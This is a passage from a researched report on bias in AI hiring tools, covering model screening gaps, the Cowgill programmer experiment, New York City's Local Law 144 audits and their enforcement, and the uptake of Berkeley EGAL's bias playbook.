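| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 1.92 in favour of men | 2.12 in favour of white names |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 5.80 in favour of women | No clear gap |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 1.85 in favour of women | 0.61 in favour of Black names |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 2.12 in favour of women | 1.04 in favour of Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No clear gap | No clear gap |
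| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 0.67 in favour of women | 1.60 in favour of Black names |

Someone could summarise these results with a single figure, as UN Women did with the tracker. Eleven of the 13 models had a statistically significant gender gap, so the headline could be that 85% of AI models show gender bias. Few readers would guess that ten of the 11 favoured women, or that the gap was below one percentage point in seven of them.

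This method also allows a comparison with human employers. Gao and colleagues copied the design of a field experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Those employers favoured white names by 1.6 percentage points, slightly less than GPT-3.5-turbo did.

The test covers only entry-level jobs and one set of instructions, and real employers would usually give a model more information. None of the models is newer than April 2026. The gender gaps in the table are averages over many kinds of job, and an average can hide large differences, as it did at pymetrics.

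SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) reports expert reactions to a November 2026 PNAS study that found such a pattern. Language models marked down candidates whose sex was in the minority in an occupation. The penalties for women and men nearly cancelled out on average, but in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers were women, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, concludes that auditors should test hiring systems one occupation at a time.

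## Evidence on whether the advice works and who has used it

The best evidence on the plays comes from an experiment with engineers who write algorithms and from a New York City law that has required bias audits of hiring tools since 2023.

### Diverse teams and better data

Smith and Rustagi wrote in SSIR that a recent study had shown "diverse demographic groups are better at decreasing algorithmic bias". They probably meant an experiment that Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had described three months earlier in *Biased Programmers?* The experiment was careful, but its finding was different from the one Smith and Rustagi reported.

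Cowgill and colleagues recruited about 400 machine learning engineers. Roughly 80% were taking a university bootcamp and the rest were more experienced freelancers. Each wrote a program to predict people's maths scores from the biographical details on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers randomly put each engineer in one of four groups:

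- The first group got training data that left out some kinds of people, as real data often do.
- The second got representative data.
- The third got the same flawed data as the first, with a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth got the flawed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for the missing people.

An abstract of the study, *Biased Programmers or Biased Data*, calls the flawed version a "dataset of convenience" because it contained people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths. Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards for good performance. They tested for discrimination directly by having the programs score pairs of candidates who differed only in gender.

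Most of the bias came from the training data. Engineers with representative data wrote less biased programs, and a third of that benefit came from extra effort. They worked longer and responded more to the rewards, apparently because an extra hour of work achieves more with good data. This is good evidence for the play on datasets, and it suggests that bonuses for fairness will achieve less for the money if the data are poor.

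The engineers' own identities mattered much less. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who did well on a test of unconscious gender bias wrote less biased code. The experiment could have missed some differences, since only around 20 of the engineers (about 5%) were Black or Latino.

Diversity did help when predictions were averaged. Two men's prediction errors tended to be more alike than a man's and a woman's, so averaging a man's and a woman's predictions cancelled out more of the error than averaging two men's. In an invented example, each programmer's predictions typically miss by 10 points. If two programmers' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of their predictions typically misses by about 9.5 points. If the correlation is 0.2, it misses by about 7.7.

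But if both programs also underrate women by 5 points, their average will too, because averaging can't remove an error that both programs share. So a mixed pair can be more accurate without being any fairer to women.

The engineers also worked alone, and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether people on a diverse team notice problems by talking to each other. That is a large part of the case for the play. The experiment doesn't test the "multidisciplinary" part either, such as having a gender expert question a proxy like Gild's.

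The result is easy to misread. VentureBeat corrected its headline and article; the original headline apparently called white men the worst at reducing AI bias, judging by the article's web address. Little other research exists to check the result against. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, complain of a "deafening silence" about programmers' role in reducing bias.

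### Reminders, guidance and debiasing

The results for the other two groups in the experiment are relevant to ethics training. The reminder made the programs more accurate, mainly by making their predictions less erratic, but had little effect on bias. The paper on correcting the data worked for engineers who understood it, but most didn't follow its advice and wrote worse programs than engineers who got only the reminder. A company that sends its developers written guidance should therefore check that they can use it.

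The hiring company pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built, according to Bommasani and colleagues, and outside researchers funded by pymetrics confirmed that seven of its models were trained with a constraint for this purpose. Even so, about one in ten positions failed the four-fifths test for Black applicants. The failure rate might have been much higher without the debiasing, but the study has no comparison group to test this. It does show that a fairness step during development can't replace checks on real applicants.

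### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. The city has enforced it since 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

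The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though the employer might be breaking other discrimination laws.

The audits also cover only sex, race and ethnicity, not disability or age. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) therefore calls them disparate impact audits instead of bias audits.

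For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city's rules apply to a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than anything else or lets it overrule a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this test, so an outsider can't tell whether a company with no published audit is breaking the law or has a tool the rules don't apply to. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance".

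In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone. The 53% isn't a failure rate for hiring tools in general, because employers with poor results had a reason not to publish them, and because each audit covers many groups, any of which could have a low ratio.

Missing data make the results harder to trust, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's, and another 50 applicants don't give their sex. If those 50 were all women whom the tool rejected, it selected 45 of 150 women and the true ratio is 0.6. If they were all women whom it selected, the ratio is about 1.27.

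Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed, more realistically, that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else.

Some audits had little to do with how the employer used the tool. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers and kinds of job, and it allows invented "test data" when there isn't enough real data. At least one auditor gave fake applicants scores from a random number generator instead of from the hiring tool, so the test couldn't detect bias in the tool.

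Pooling can also hide bias in particular jobs, as it did at pymetrics. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, says in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that the legal risk generally falls on the employer. A vendor's clean audit therefore protects an employer less than it may seem to.

### The official review of the law

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32.

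The city relied mostly on complaints to find offenders, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its 311 hotline never reached the right department. Applicants also often don't know that an AI tool has screened them, according to the Comptroller's statement, which the blog 100percentbronx (2025) reposted. Complaints were therefore a weak basis for enforcement, because employers that break the law by not telling anyone about the tool are the least likely to draw them.

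The department accepted most of the recommendations, including better training and better routing of complaints. The Comptroller published a later report in August 2026, but it was about the city government's own AI (City & State, 2026).

Enforcement may now get tougher. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his AI strategy stresses enforcing the city's existing laws. But stricter enforcement would not stop employers from pooling data or publishing a terrible ratio, because the law allows both.

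New York's experience is better evidence about this law than about audits in general. Many of these employers wanted a document to publish, whereas a company that audits its own system to find problems can choose harder tests and act on the results. Gender Shades, in which outside researchers chose the test, is a more encouraging case.

### Practice inside companies

Interviews with people who build AI suggest why companies often don't follow through on plans to build it responsibly. For her doctoral dissertation, *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners who design, develop or govern AI systems. They said their organisations put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection, and many said nobody consistently enforced their employers' ethical standards. Plans to design responsibly weakened as deadlines approached. Several wanted outside rules, such as the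 EU's AI Act, because without them each company decides for itself what fairness means.

This fits Smith's view that managers control the pace and incentives that shape ethical work. But nine interviews are too few to show how common the problem is. Malone-Gawu also didn't measure bias in anyone's system, so her study supports Smith's account of the problem more than the proposed remedy.

### Plays without a direct test

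None of this research tests the plays on corporate social responsibility or on using the company's voice. It doesn't directly test the play on internal governance either, because it doesn't compare companies that have an ethics board or a head of AI ethics with similar companies that don't. The city's law only shows what can happen when a government imposes one part of governance on companies.

The closest evidence on the play about ethical culture is the reminder in Cowgill's experiment. Smith recommends giving staff time to stop and think, and a reminder is a much weaker measure. These studies also didn't test datasheets, model cards, or involving the people a system affects.

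A large company could test some of the playbook's advice by randomly assigning half of its product teams to hold a bias review before launch, then comparing error rates for different groups of users in products with and without the review. It could also record how long the reviews delayed launches. The plays on social responsibility and the company's voice would be much harder to test, because they are meant to change conditions outside the company.

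### Who lists the playbook and who recommends it

The playbook's entry in the OECD catalogue invites users to submit use cases, but it had none in December 2025. This is only weak evidence that nobody uses the playbook, since companies have little reason to report to a catalogue. The OECD says it doesn't vet or endorse the tools it lists. At least one library of guides for social impact organisations also lists the playbook.

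A recommendation from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, means more because someone there chose the playbook as a model. In its guidance on diversity and inclusion in AI, CSIRO (2023) advises organisations to build responsible AI leadership using resources such as "UC Berkeley's Equity Fluent Leadership Playbook". EGAL has published several playbooks under that name and CSIRO doesn't say which it means, but given the subject, it is almost certainly the one on AI bias.

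Smith and Rustagi's research has also reached people who may never have opened the playbook, for instance through UN Women's use of the 133-system figure. But listings, recommendations and quoted figures aren't evidence that a company has carried out any of the plays. For that, a company would have to say what it changed and ideally publish its error rates from before and after the change.

### The Google case and Smith's course

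The ideas have a clearer record of use in teaching. *Responsible AI* (McElhaney, Smith, Rustagi and colleagues, 2022) is a business school case about how Google adopted its AI principles, what structures it created to apply them and how employees led from the bottom up. Students then work through a real problem Google faced in applying the principles. The case is close to the playbook's play on governance, and students have to deal with conflicts that a list of recommendations can leave out.

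Smith later used the case in Responsible AI Innovation and Management, a course she created at Haas. The first class, in early 2024, had 54 undergraduates and a full waiting list, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads. Several MBA students asked to take it for credit. The school didn't allow it, but some sat in anyway.

Smith taught much of the course through debates, assigning students their sides. One student began the course wanting heavy regulation of AI companies. He became less sure after a classmate argued that limiting development to a few licensed companies could shut out underrepresented communities. Students also asked ChatGPT about its own biases and criticised its answers. For the last assignment, each student wrote a personal strategy for using AI, and groups wrote a strategy for a real or invented company.

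That assignment is good practice for a future manager, but the article was written too early to cover what the students later did at work. By then Smith was also running a new responsible AI initiative through Berkeley's AI research lab, in addition to her work on the subject at EGAL.

### EGAL's later priorities

Work on AI bias was still a visible part of what EGAL did in 2022. Its report to donors, *Philanthropic Impact Update 2022*, mentions the Google case and a talk Smith gave in Paris on reducing bias in AI. Smith and Rustagi also ran a workshop on justice in language technology at FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness in computing. But the centre's new playbook that year was about belonging at work, and it came with surveys, questions for performance reviews and a deck of conversation cards. EGAL also piloted workshops at Meta on inclusive language in the company's products.

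The playbook on AI bias doesn't appear in EGAL's *Philanthropic Impact Update 2023*. The main new tool was an online guide to inclusive language, developed with Google's support. In a fellowship with Google's Responsible Innovation team, two groups of graduate students compared ordinary product design with a version meant to be more equitable. McElhaney wrote that leaders in diversity, equity and inclusion faced "considerable headwinds", and that EGAL had deepened its focus on leadership tools and strategies.

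By 2025 women's sports had become a major theme at EGAL. Its *Philanthropic Impact Update 2025* describes a new MBA course on the business of women's sports and a leadership academy for people who work in the field. The centre also helped deliver leadership programmes for employees of Regeneron and NVIDIA. The course that EGAL called "Equity Fluent Leadership and Personal Brand" in 2022 and 2023 was now called "Leadership and Personal Brand".

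This report doesn't mention the playbook either, but EGAL was still funding research on AI bias. It sponsored a study in *Nature* of 1.4 million images and nine language models, which found that online platforms and AI models portray women as younger and less experienced than men, especially in high-status jobs. EGAL warns that this can affect hiring by making women seem less qualified to lead.
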